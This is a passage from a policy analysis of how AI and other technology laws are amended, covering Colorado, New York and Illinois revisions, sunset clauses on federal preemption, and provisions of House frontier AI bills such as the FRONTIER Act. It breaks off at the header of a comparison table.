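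In those two years, Colorado learned mainly what compliance would cost and which duties each group would accept. It couldn't learn whether impact assessments reduce discrimination, because the act never took effect. The assessments may well have been a poor use of money for small firms, but the legislature dropped them without evidence either way.

Colorado's legislature passed the replacement 11 days after Rodriguez introduced it, but the interest groups had needed almost two years to agree on its contents. A count of the state's formal veto points would have missed most of that delay. As with the EU's AI Act, an approaching start date forced legislators to decide whether to postpone the 2024 act, replace it or let it take effect, and each postponement set a new deadline for a deal.

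### New York's amendment

New York also amended its main AI law soon after the governor signed it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In this common New York procedure, the governor and legislative leaders agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the leaders then introduce a second bill with the changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto unless New York adopted California's text.

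City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's opening offer on the RAISE Act was almost word for word California's SB 53, though legislators won back some stronger provisions. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main change in scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, is that the heaviest duties now fall on frontier developers with large revenues, whereas the original identified them by their use of computing power. A revenue test won't go out of date as training gets cheaper, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

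New York's amendment shouldn't count as a fast correction, even though it came only about three months after the original signature, because Hochul and the legislature were finishing a negotiation and nobody had yet found a fault by applying the law. The amendment does show that one state will borrow another's text, but California's SB 53 had not yet taken effect, and so was untested, when Hochul proposed its wording in December 2025.

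### Three slower corrections

Older state technology laws have had time to fail in practice. The three here are well known for their problems, so they are weak evidence of how the average state law fares.

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and left them wondering what would happen to their prints. The act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless.

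Employers then began using fingerprint scanners as time clocks, so a worker might be scanned several times a day. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan without consent was a separate violation. White Castle, the hamburger chain being sued, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The court suggested that the legislature look at the problem. In August 2024, 18 months after the ruling, Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

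That is fairly quick measured from the ruling, but companies had been asking for changes since a wave of lawsuits began around 2015, and several bills to narrow the act had failed. Privacy groups opposed those bills because the act was working as they had hoped, and in 2021 it led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook. Much of the delay came from disagreement about whether the law needed correcting.

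In 1995 Utah became the first state to give digital signatures legal force. Its act relied on one method, in which a licensed company confirms who owns a cryptographic key. Washington and Minnesota passed similar acts. Businesses mostly preferred simpler methods, such as a password or a click on "I agree", and few companies sought a licence. In 2000 Utah adopted a uniform law that accepts electronic signatures of any kind, which made the 1995 act almost redundant. The legislature repealed the older act in 2006.

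The old act was outdated for at least six years, but the delay probably did little harm because businesses could ignore the act. A legislature has little reason to spend time on a law that nobody uses. A long delay in correcting such a law is therefore weak evidence of how long a state would tolerate a harmful rule.

In 1975 a California agency began requiring the foam inside furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers met the test by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Because few wanted to make separate sofas for California, the chemicals ended up in homes across the country. Researchers later found the chemicals in household dust and in people's blood, and linked some of them to health problems. Fire scientists also doubted that the treated foam did much to prevent fires, since a sofa's fabric usually catches fire first.

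Bills to restrict the chemicals or change the test failed repeatedly from 2007, as chemical manufacturers lobbied heavily against them. In May 2012 the Chicago Tribune published an investigation of that lobbying, and a month later Governor Jerry Brown told the agency to rewrite the standard. The new version, which tests whether the fabric smoulders, became mandatory in January 2015. The agency could have changed the rule at any time, but for decades nobody with enough power insisted on it. Once the governor did, the change took about two and a half years.

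Congress made the new California test a national standard from 2021. Most of the country therefore got both the mistake and its correction from California.

### What makes a state law hard to change

Several features of state government can keep a law in place even when most legislators would like to change it. The clearest is the voter initiative, which lets citizens or companies put a proposed law directly on the ballot. In California, the legislature can't amend a law passed this way without voter approval, unless the initiative permits it.

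Proposition 22, which California voters approved in November 2020, shows how strict the terms for amending a ballot measure can be. Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on the campaign to classify their drivers as independent contractors. The legislature can amend most of the measure only with a seven-eighths vote in each house, and only to further its purpose. That requires 35 votes in the 40-member Senate, so six senators can block an amendment.

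An initiative can also allow revision in only one direction. Another measure on the same ballot, Proposition 24, tightened California's 2018 privacy law and lets the legislature amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. A company or campaign group that wanted to make an AI rule hard to change could use either model. The risk varies by state. Colorado's legislature can amend a voter-passed statute as it would any other, and voters in New York and Illinois can't pass statutes by initiative.

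Short sessions are a smaller obstacle. Colorado's legislature meets for 120 days a year, ending in May. Texas, which also has an AI law, convenes its legislature for 140 days every other year. If a flaw is equally likely to appear on any day, legislators would wait on average just under three months for a regular session in Colorado and about eight months in Texas. Governors can shorten the wait by calling a special session, though in Colorado's 2025 special session legislators only postponed the AI law.

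Short sessions can also lead to mistakes. Both Colorado laws passed in the last days of a session, when legislators had little time to look for errors. In Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), State Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the state's 2024 act, called late bills "par for the course" on complex subjects.

A third difficulty, as with the furniture rule, is that when firms follow a large state's rule everywhere, people in other states live with its effects but can't vote for the legislators or governor who could change it. Ohio, for example, can add its own requirements, but it can't make manufacturers produce a separate sofa for Ohio. SB 53 could have a similar reach, and the Californian officials who review its definitions each year have no duty to consider what the rest of the country needs.

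### Revising alone and learning from others

The phrase "laboratories of democracy", which goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, combines two benefits of state diversity that can occur separately. A state can revise its own law without waiting for Congress, and states can learn from one another's results. Illinois, for example, fixed its damages rule without copying another state. Washington and Minnesota copied Utah's signature law but didn't learn whether it worked.

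There is reasonable evidence that states can revise their own laws. Colorado replaced its AI act in two years, and Illinois amended its law 18 months after a court ruling. Congress, by comparison, has still not corrected the 180-day email rule of 1986. But the revisions in Colorado, New York and Illinois all reduced what companies had to do or pay. California's Proposition 24 tightened the state's privacy law two years after the original passed, but voters approved it directly, bypassing the legislature. The resulting rules on automated decisions do not take effect until January 2027, more than six years after the vote.

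Political scientists have found some evidence that states learn from each other, mostly outside technology policy. Craig Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied a health insurance programme for children that each state could design itself. States were more likely to copy features from states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Learning was easier in that programme than it is with AI laws, because every state was pursuing the same goal and officials could measure success with a single figure.

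Politics can also interfere with learning. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Daniel Butler and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which American city officials were less interested in a policy when it came from places with different politics from their own. The bias shrank when they heard that the policy had succeeded, so good evidence can reduce partisan suspicion if someone collects it.

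Almost no state has corrected its own AI law. Other states watched Colorado's difficulties with its law. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Texas narrowed its own proposal until it applied mostly to government agencies. These states could learn from Colorado how much opposition such a law would meet, but not whether it would protect anyone.

Better evidence could start to arrive in 2027, when California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new law both take effect on 1 January. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes how they differ. California covers only systems that make decisions without real human involvement and exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado covers even tools that only assist a decision-maker and applies to organisations of any size. California often requires a way to opt out before a decision is made, whereas Colorado relies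 more on explanation and review afterwards.

Researchers could compare how many people use each right, and how often a human reviewer changes the result. They could also compare the incident reports that frontier developers file under California's and New York's different deadlines. But the states would have to publish comparable figures, and a state that expects others to run experiments has less reason to pay for its own.

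### The argument over the patchwork

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, thinks the laboratory argument fails for AI. He told a House subcommittee that it does not work when one or two large states effectively set the standard for the whole country (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He counted almost 50 AI-related bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York. He wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models and to stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments. Under his proposal, states would still enforce their general laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms.

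Thierer cites a 1997 article on internet regulation in which the law professor Dan Burk argues that if online companies everywhere follow the strictest state's rules, no other state can test a lighter rule, because its companies will keep obeying the strict one. On this view, differences among states allow tests only of stricter rules.

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that AI is too large and fast-moving a subject for one legislature, and that "parallel beats serial". He notes that Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law since the internet began. He wants Congress to set minimum rules for national dangers and leave states free to go further. In his view, the cost of following several state laws is a "rounding error" for the few rich companies that the frontier laws cover.

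Thierer's objection is strong against rules on how companies build models, but much weaker against most of what the states have passed. If California required developers to train models in a certain way, they would probably do so for every customer, and no other state could observe what happens without that requirement. Reporting duties, however, can differ between states. A developer can send California a report within 15 days and New York one within 72 hours, at modest cost. Colorado can likewise require employers to notify job applicants in Denver without affecting applicants in Ohio.

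Weinberg's argument works best for problems that Congress has ignored, since fifty legislatures will notice more of them than one will. It works less well for variety, because he says independent bodies produce independent ideas, but New York took most of its frontier law from California. This overlap makes compliance cheaper, which weakens the complaint about fifty regimes, but it also leaves fewer differences to learn from. His point about cost doesn't extend to Colorado, whose law applies to small employers as well as the largest AI companies.

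## Sunset clauses on rules and on preemption

Colorado's legislators agreed on a new AI law only when the old one was about to take effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to apply. A sunset clause creates such a deadline deliberately. Some supporters of federal preemption offer one as reassurance, since a ban on state AI laws looks less risky if it will expire.

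### Who has to find the votes

Gersen points out in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that a temporary law differs formally from a permanent one only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Suppose Congress requires AI developers to report safety incidents. If the duty is permanent, opponents normally need a majority in the House, 60 senators and the president to repeal it. If it expires in 2030, its backers need all of those to renew it, and 41 senators can block renewal by refusing to close debate. Adler and Walker, in *Delegation and Time* (2020), call this a shift in the "burden of inertia".

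The argument for sunset clauses dates to the first Congress. During a 1789 tariff debate, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts warned that if the tariff had no end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal.

Gersen divides the effort a law requires into passing it and later defending it. A temporary law is usually easier to pass because opponents have less to fear from it. Its supporters also rarely have to defend it in the first few years, because opponents can wait for it to expire. But to keep the law after that, supporters have to pass it again. Gersen finds no general reason to think a temporary law takes more or less total effort than a permanent one.

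A sunset also affects what a law is worth to the people who want it. If preemption saves a company v a year, and the company multiplies the value of each further year of delay by δ, permanent preemption is worth v/(1 − δ) today. Preemption that lasts n years and then certainly ends is worth

v(1 − δ^n)/(1 − δ).

With δ at 0.9, three years of preemption are worth about 27 per cent as much as permanent preemption, so companies should concede much less to get them. But suppose Congress renews the law with probability r each time it comes up, and never revives it after a lapse. The temporary law is then worth this share of a permanent one:

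(1 − δ^n)/(1 − rδ^n).

If r is 0.9, the share is 79 per cent, so preemption with a sunset that everyone expects Congress to cancel is worth nearly as much to the companies as preemption without one.

Gersen argues for temporary laws mainly because legislators know more at the second vote than at the first. Public alarm about a new risk may also have faded by then, and lobbyists who will need the legislators' trust again have some reason not to mislead them. However, a deadline only makes legislators decide again, and they can still decide badly. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, and Gersen finds that renewal debates range from perfunctory to as intense as those on permanent laws. Kysar (2011), by contrast, argues that sunsets tend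 not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

Temporary rules can also produce misleading evidence. A developer that expects a reporting duty to last three years might fill in the forms by hand rather than build a proper monitoring system. Congress would then learn how companies treat a temporary duty, which may be a poor guide to how they would treat a permanent one.

### Internet taxes

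In October 1998 Congress barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Supporters wanted to protect a young industry while a commission studied how governments should tax electronic commerce. The commission reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations.

Congress repeatedly extended its temporary ban on taxing Internet access. Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) counts eight extensions, including several short ones in 2014 and 2015. The ban lapsed in November 2003, and Congress restored it retroactively 13 months later. Congress made it permanent in February 2016.

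At least one of the renewals, the 2007 extension, followed months of hearings and debate, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). The extension changed the definition of internet access and several other provisions. Some participants wanted a permanent ban, while others wanted the ban to lapse so that states could tax internet access.

By 2016 internet access was no longer a young industry, so the original reason for the ban had largely gone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* notes that the ban caused some economic waste and led to different taxes on similar services depending on how companies delivered them. *Congress Should End*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that focuses on state budgets, argued for returning the decision to the states. But letting the ban lapse would have looked like voting for a tax on everybody's internet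 bill. A permanent ban may still have been good policy, but when the sunset gave Congress chances to find out, Congress mostly changed the expiration date without reviewing the policy.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access, is the closest precedent for a temporary ban on state AI laws, and supporters of such a ban often cite it. The Center for American Progress replies that the tax ban covered one well-defined activity, unlike the AI moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. That distinction is fair, but the history also gives reason to doubt that a temporary ban will end on its expiry date. The tax ban was meant to last three years, but it lasted, with interruptions, for more than 17 and then became permanent.

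### Foreign surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. They inevitably collect some Americans' messages too. Congress passed the section in 2008 and set it to expire in 2012. It was renewed in 2012 without substantive changes, and in January 2018 with modest limits on searches for Americans' messages. In April 2024 Congress added more limits and renewed the section for only two years. An amendment that year to require a warrant for most searches for Americans' messages failed in the House on a tied vote.

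The next deadline, in April 2026, led mostly to delay. House leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) attributes both defeats to Republican defections. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written explanations for its searches for information on Americans.

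The Senate declined to take up that bill, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and instead passed a 45-day extension by voice vote. The House accepted the extension hours before the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 12 June.

The sunset on section 702 has given privacy advocates bargaining power. The law's supporters need new votes every few years to keep it, and they have usually had to accept some limits in return. The 1986 email law has no expiry date, and even a unanimous House vote was not enough to get a warrant requirement through the Senate. The two laws differ in other ways, but similar groups of privacy advocates and investigators have fought over both, so the contrast is fairly good evidence that it matters whether a law lapses or continues by default.

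Even here, the deadline does not necessarily end surveillance. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that the government has previously sought to renew its surveillance directives before Section 702 expired, so that collection could continue afterwards. Supporters of a law have less reason to compromise if they can limit the effects of a lapse.

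The PATRIOT Act shows that some temporary provisions of a law can become permanent while others expire. Congress passed it weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set most of its enhanced surveillance powers to expire in 2005. Adler and Walker describe how Congress debated the 16 expiring sections, added reforms and made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, which lapsed for one day in 2015 before Congress passed substantial changes. Both expired in March 2020 after Congress failed to agree on another renewal.

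### Cybersecurity information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share technical details of cyberattacks with the government and each other. It had a ten-year term and expired on 30 September 2025, despite broad support from industry and both parties.

Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, objected to a simple renewal. House leaders put a short extension into a general spending bill, but the Senate did not pass it before the government shut down. The act lapsed for six weeks, until Congress ended the shutdown on 12 November and revived the act only to the end of January. The House draft on AI released in June 2026 included an extension through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

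Companies lost these protections because one senator objected and the extension depended on an unrelated budget dispute, though hardly anyone in Congress had decided to end them. The lapse lasted six weeks, which was probably short enough to limit the damage. An AI law protecting employees who report dangers would be more vulnerable to such a lapse, because an engineer who knew the protection might expire could reasonably decide to stay quiet.

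### Idaho and Australia

Idaho's administrative rules expire every year unless the legislature extends them, which it normally does for all of them at once. In April 2019 the two chambers disagreed over how they should review rules and adjourned without extending any, so the entire code, more than 8,000 pages, was due to expire on 1 July.

Adler and Walker mention that Idaho "apparently let its entire regulatory code sunset", but most of the rules survived. Governor Brad Little had agencies reissue the rules he wanted to keep, on a temporary basis, and let the rest expire. This removed some outdated text that nobody had bothered to repeal. But nobody could properly review 8,000 pages in less than three months, and because the legislature failed to act, much of its power to decide which rules continued passed to the governor.

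Australia avoids this pile-up by giving each national regulation its own expiry date, about ten years after officials register it. Parliament gets a list of the expiring regulations about 18 months in advance. A department that still needs a regulation usually makes a new one, and the attorney-general can move some dates so that related regulations expire together. This arrangement is much better for careful review, but ten years would be far too long for a computing threshold.

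American states tried something similar for agencies in the 1970s. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one within five years. According to Adler and Walker, some reviews cost at least as much as the state saved by closing unnecessary programmes. Gersen cites Guido Calabresi, a judge and legal scholar, who thought the laws had removed only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway.

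### When a rule expires and when preemption expires

An AI bill can put a sunset on the duties it creates, on its limits on state law, or on both. The table shows what would happen if Congress could not agree on a renewal.

| Federal duties | Limits on state law | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Permanent | Both continue |
| Permanent | Expire | Federal duties continue, and states can add to them |
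| Expire | Permanent | The duties end, and states cannot replace them |
| Expire | Expire | States regulate alone, as they do now |

If the federal duties expire, a deadlock in Congress benefits the companies subject to them. Those companies can wait, while supporters of the duties need 60 votes in the Senate and may have to offer something in return, such as broader preemption. If the limits on state law expire, a deadlock benefits people who want states to regulate. The companies then need the votes, and they may have to accept stronger federal duties to get them.

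Deadlock is a likely outcome. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, each party will have more than the 41 votes it needs to block a renewal. The numbers will be different by the time a new law expires, but neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. Whoever drafts the sunset clause therefore chooses which side will have to make concessions in a few years.

Rules against catastrophic harm are poor candidates for a sunset clause. They should be quicker to tighten than to loosen, but a sunset removes them automatically, even if no one has shown that they are unnecessary. A clause requiring review would be safer, although legislators can ignore the review. A sunset makes more sense for a burdensome emergency measure, or for a rule whose expiry would do little lasting damage, such as one requiring a new form of notice for job applicants.

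Putting a sunset clause on every AI rule would be a mistake. In The Hill's *The inherent paradox of AI regulation* (2024), the former technology executive Roger Cochetti proposes that lawmakers sunset all their AI rules every few years, because what makes sense in 2024 may be counterproductive by 2029. He is right about the pace of change, but under his proposal good rules could lapse by accident along with bad ones. Adler and Walker, who generally favour sunsets, call a universal requirement "bold, yet foolish".

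*After the sunset*, an analysis of temporary laws, argues that these laws can continue to affect how people behave after they expire. For example, a developer that has built a system for detecting incidents might keep using it after a rule expires, but would have less reason to tell the government what the system found.

#### How quickly states could act again

When preemption expires, states regain the power to regulate, but their residents may not be protected immediately. A federal clause that only stops states from enforcing their laws would presumably let existing laws take effect again when it ended. If the clause also stopped states from adopting laws, states would have to start from the beginning. Texas could need more than a year to reach its next regular legislative session, and Colorado took two years to settle on a workable text.

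Congress could shorten the gap by letting states pass laws during the preemption period that take effect only when it ends. Companies would then know which state laws to expect and whether a renewal was worth lobbying for. No state could enforce its law until the federal limit had expired, though companies might well object that passing the laws sooner would start the patchwork early.

### Three years or two

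Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who writes about AI policy, has proposed a three-year limit on some state AI laws. *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls it a "learning period", during which politicians would hold back while courts applied existing liability law. The period would end automatically, but federal duties to publish safety information would be permanent.

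The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would limit states more narrowly than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop them from imposing new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, required disclosures and mental health. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI. In return for the limits on states, developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish a safety framework, and those with 25 million monthly users would generally have to publish a description of how they intend their models to behave.

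Bullock thinks Ball's proposal strikes roughly the right balance, but he considers the mental health category too broad and doubts that a three-year sunset is short enough. He was writing in November 2025, and three years earlier the public had not yet seen ChatGPT. He suggests that two years might work for narrowly defined types of state law, because Congress and the states could keep adjusting the boundary between federal and state authority as they learned.

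One argument for the extra year is that Congress would have more experience to study before preparing for renewal. If Congress enacted Ball's draft on 1 July 2027, the largest developers would have until late December to publish their first documents. If preparing for renewal took a year, Congress would have about six months of experience to study beforehand with a two-year limit, or about 18 months with a three-year limit.

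But a longer term leaves mistakes in place for longer. If Congress revisits the limits only when they expire, and a serious flaw is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for a review is one year under a two-year term and 18 months under a three-year term. Neither term would give an agency much time to write detailed federal rules, since major rules have taken about four years on average. But once preemption expired, states could at least act while the agency was still working.

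Bullock has the better argument about limits on state law, because Congress can extend them if they work. If they expire too soon, companies pay extra compliance costs until Congress acts, which is easier to repair than a serious accident that a state law might have prevented.

The chance of automatic renewal probably matters more than whether the term is two years or three. In the earlier formula, with a 90 per cent chance of renewal, cutting the term from three years to two reduces the value of preemption from 79 to 70 per cent of a permanent ban. Keeping the three-year term but cutting the chance of renewal to 50 per cent reduces it to 43 per cent. The probabilities are invented, but the results suggest that people negotiating the length of a sunset should also ask what would make Congress reconsider preemption at the sunset date instead of renewing it automatically.

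### Choosing what happens at the deadline

Adler and Walker suggest that the default after a law expires should be unpleasant for groups on both sides but not disastrous. Much of the Farm Bill, which Congress usually renews every five years, would revert to farm laws from the 1930s if a lapse lasted long enough. That prospect gives both sides a reason to negotiate, although Congress has still missed deadlines and passed temporary extensions. The Food and Drug Administration's power to collect fees from drug companies also expires every five years. Congress has renewed it regularly, because without the fees the agency would have to lay off staff and companies would wait longer for decisions on their drugs.

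A milder default can work too. The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender that supports American exports, lost its authority for five months in 2015. During that time it could not take on new business but continued to manage its existing loans. Congress then renewed it with changes, including a larger financial reserve and a chief risk officer.

A federal AI law could be written so that, if Congress doesn't renew it, existing reporting duties continue, states regain their power to add to them, and the agency loses its power to update thresholds or grant exemptions. Companies would want a renewal to limit state laws and keep exemptions available, while supporters of stricter rules would want one so that the agency could update an outdated threshold. Both sides would have reason to negotiate promptly, and basic protections would remain if the talks failed.

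#### Evidence and starting dates

The law should also specify what evidence legislators will need and who will collect it. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, warns that legislators can win over opponents by promising a review that never happens. He recommends setting the criteria in advance and suggests that university centres on AI law could serve as independent evaluators. To evaluate preemption, they would need to compare states with and without particular rules, so Congress would have to leave some state laws in force or collect the data before suspending them.

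Frazier also recommends conditional start dates, or sunrise clauses, which he and Dickinson have proposed elsewhere. For example, California's privacy agency fell behind in writing its rules, and a court delayed their enforcement. Legislators could have postponed the companies' duties until the agency had hired a set number of technical and operational staff. That would be fairer to companies than enforcement by an unprepared agency. But an administration that disliked the duties could block them by not hiring anyone, so the condition needs a deadline after which the duties begin anyway.

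A sunset period that starts when a law is signed can expire before the law takes effect. A two-year sunset running from the signing of Colorado's 2024 act would have ended the act before any company had to comply, leaving no evidence about whether it worked. The period for testing a duty should therefore start on the day companies have to comply. For preemption, the sunset period should start on the day states lose their power to regulate, so that federal delays do not extend the ban on state rules.

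### Signs of an empty sunset

Programmes do not stop when their authorisations expire. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office counted 971 expired authorisations for programmes that Congress was still funding, at a cost of more than $300 billion that year. The Clean Air Act's authorisation ran out in 1998, but the Environmental Protection Agency still enforces the act. Adler and Walker describe how this helped opponents block reform in the early 1990s. Changes to several environmental laws had support in both parties, but House leaders and most large environmental groups opposed them. Because the laws would continue anyway, the opponents could let the renewal bills die.

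Repeated renewals that change only the date are another warning sign. In 2011 Congress extended parts of the PATRIOT Act by changing only the expiration date, from "May 27, 2011" to "June 1, 2015". One such renewal may be sensible when time is short, but several in a row suggest that nobody is examining the law.

A sunset clause can also be judged by whether anyone must study the effects of the rule or preemption before it expires. The section of Ball's draft that creates the "learning period" does not require anyone to study or report on its effects. The permanent disclosure rules would produce some information about developers, but not about what the suspended state laws would have done.

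Finally, a poorly chosen date can weaken a sunset clause. If a law expires at the end of September, when the federal budget year ends, congressional leaders can easily add an extension to a spending bill that few members will vote against, and the law could lapse by accident if that bill fails. A date in the spring, well away from the budget deadline and the election, would give Congress a better chance of voting on the law itself.

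## The test applied to the proposals before Congress

Most of the frontier AI rules in the Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026, including its limits on state law, would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, has no general expiry date. The Senate negotiators had published no text when their talks stalled. Trahan's November plan would let stricter state laws stand. If Congress passes nothing, state laws will remain the main rules for frontier developers.

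The threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model is the provision most likely to become outdated in both published House texts. The comparison below therefore focuses on who could change that number and how soon.

### The June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people use AI. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office expected the draft to override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with California's rule on publishing summaries of training data and part of its law on watermarks.

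Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and, at least twice a year, hire private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations. The Secretary of Commerce could set standards for the quality of the reports and the methods for assessing catastrophic risk. But the computing and revenue thresholds would be in the statute. The director of CAISI, the federal office that tests models, would recommend updates every year, but only Congress could adopt them. California has the same arrangement under SB 53, though its legislature acts faster than Congress.

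Suppose Congress had passed the draft on 1 July 2027. The ban on state laws would have started that day, but the first frameworks and audits would not have been due until a year later. All three would have ended on 1 July 2030, so the states would have lost their powers for three years in exchange for two years of frameworks. In the first year, California could not have enforced its own framework requirement, and no federal one would have replaced it.

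The sunset has some substance because CAISI's director would have reported to Congress in January 2030, with about 18 months of frameworks, audits and incident reports to draw on. But nobody would have had to study what the suspended state laws might have achieved.

If Congress then deadlocked, the federal duties and the limits on states would end together, which would give both sides a reason to negotiate. The draft forbids states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" the laws it covers, and that wording could cause trouble. California's old statute would probably take effect again after the sunset, but a developer could argue that the legislature had to pass it again. The word "establish" would also stop states from preparing new laws before the sunset.

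Whistleblower protection is one of the few parts of the June draft's frontier AI rules without an expiry date. It covers employees and contractors who report violations of federal law concerning AI. Once the audit and transparency duties expired, they would have fewer violations to report.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that day. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. If it became law, later amendments would probably go to the same two committees, and either could hold them up.

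The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts more duties on larger developers. Anyone who deploys a new frontier model must publish a report on it. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Those with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also retain a licensed verification organisation to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

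A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. The first are due within 180 days, which looks optimistic because major federal rules have taken about four years on average. The Under Secretary must then review the requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and can tighten or loosen them.

The testing methods would be even easier to change. Each verification organisation must explain how its methods will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes", and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. A better test could therefore replace a worse one without a new statute or regulation. The June draft contains nearly the same provisions.

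#### A threshold that can only go up

The rules on who is covered are much less flexible. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill gives no power to lower them below the numbers in the statute. Every two years the Under Secretary must decide "whether an increase is warranted", and no change can take effect for at least 180 days.

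This restriction conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary is supposed to set thresholds that cover the models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, the threshold ought to fall, but only Congress could lower it. The bill is also unclear about whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

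The same provision has a smaller drafting error. It refers to subsections (l), (o) and (v) of a section whose definitions are numbered 1 to 22. Courts would presumably read the letters as the 12th, 15th and 22nd definitions, so the error should do no harm, but it shows how easily mistakes get into a bill.

#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. A developer can also ask for an order to be lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. A mistaken order should therefore last weeks or months rather than years, unless the Secretary keeps renewing it.

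These orders cannot make up for an outdated threshold, because they apply only to frontier models as the bill defines them. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be outside the Secretary's emergency power. Raising the threshold would put more models outside that power.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the procedure proved too narrow, only Congress could widen it. That is a drawback, but there is a good case for making limits on the government's own power hard to remove.

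#### The limit on state law

The FRONTIER Act overrides less state law than the June draft, but the override is permanent. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions the federal act takes over. The word "new" could lead to lawsuits over whether duties California imposed earlier remain in force.

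The limits on state law also don't match the federal duties exactly. The ban on state incident reporting covers incidents involving AI models of any size. If the Under Secretary raised the computing threshold, a developer could be exempt from the federal reporting duty while states were still barred from imposing their own. For disclosure and audits, the ban depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models, so courts might let states regulate smaller ones.

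### The Senate draft, a federal floor and no statute

The Senate proposal would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, according to Stan, citing Reuters. A definition based on capabilities might age better than a computing threshold, but someone would have to measure those capabilities, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

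For the House floor plan, we assume that Congress keeps the FRONTIER Act's duties but replaces its limit on state law with a clause preserving stricter state requirements. The new House could easily write something different. The table summarises the options.

| Option | Fixed by statute | Left to officials | What expires | If Congress deadlocks | Easier direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
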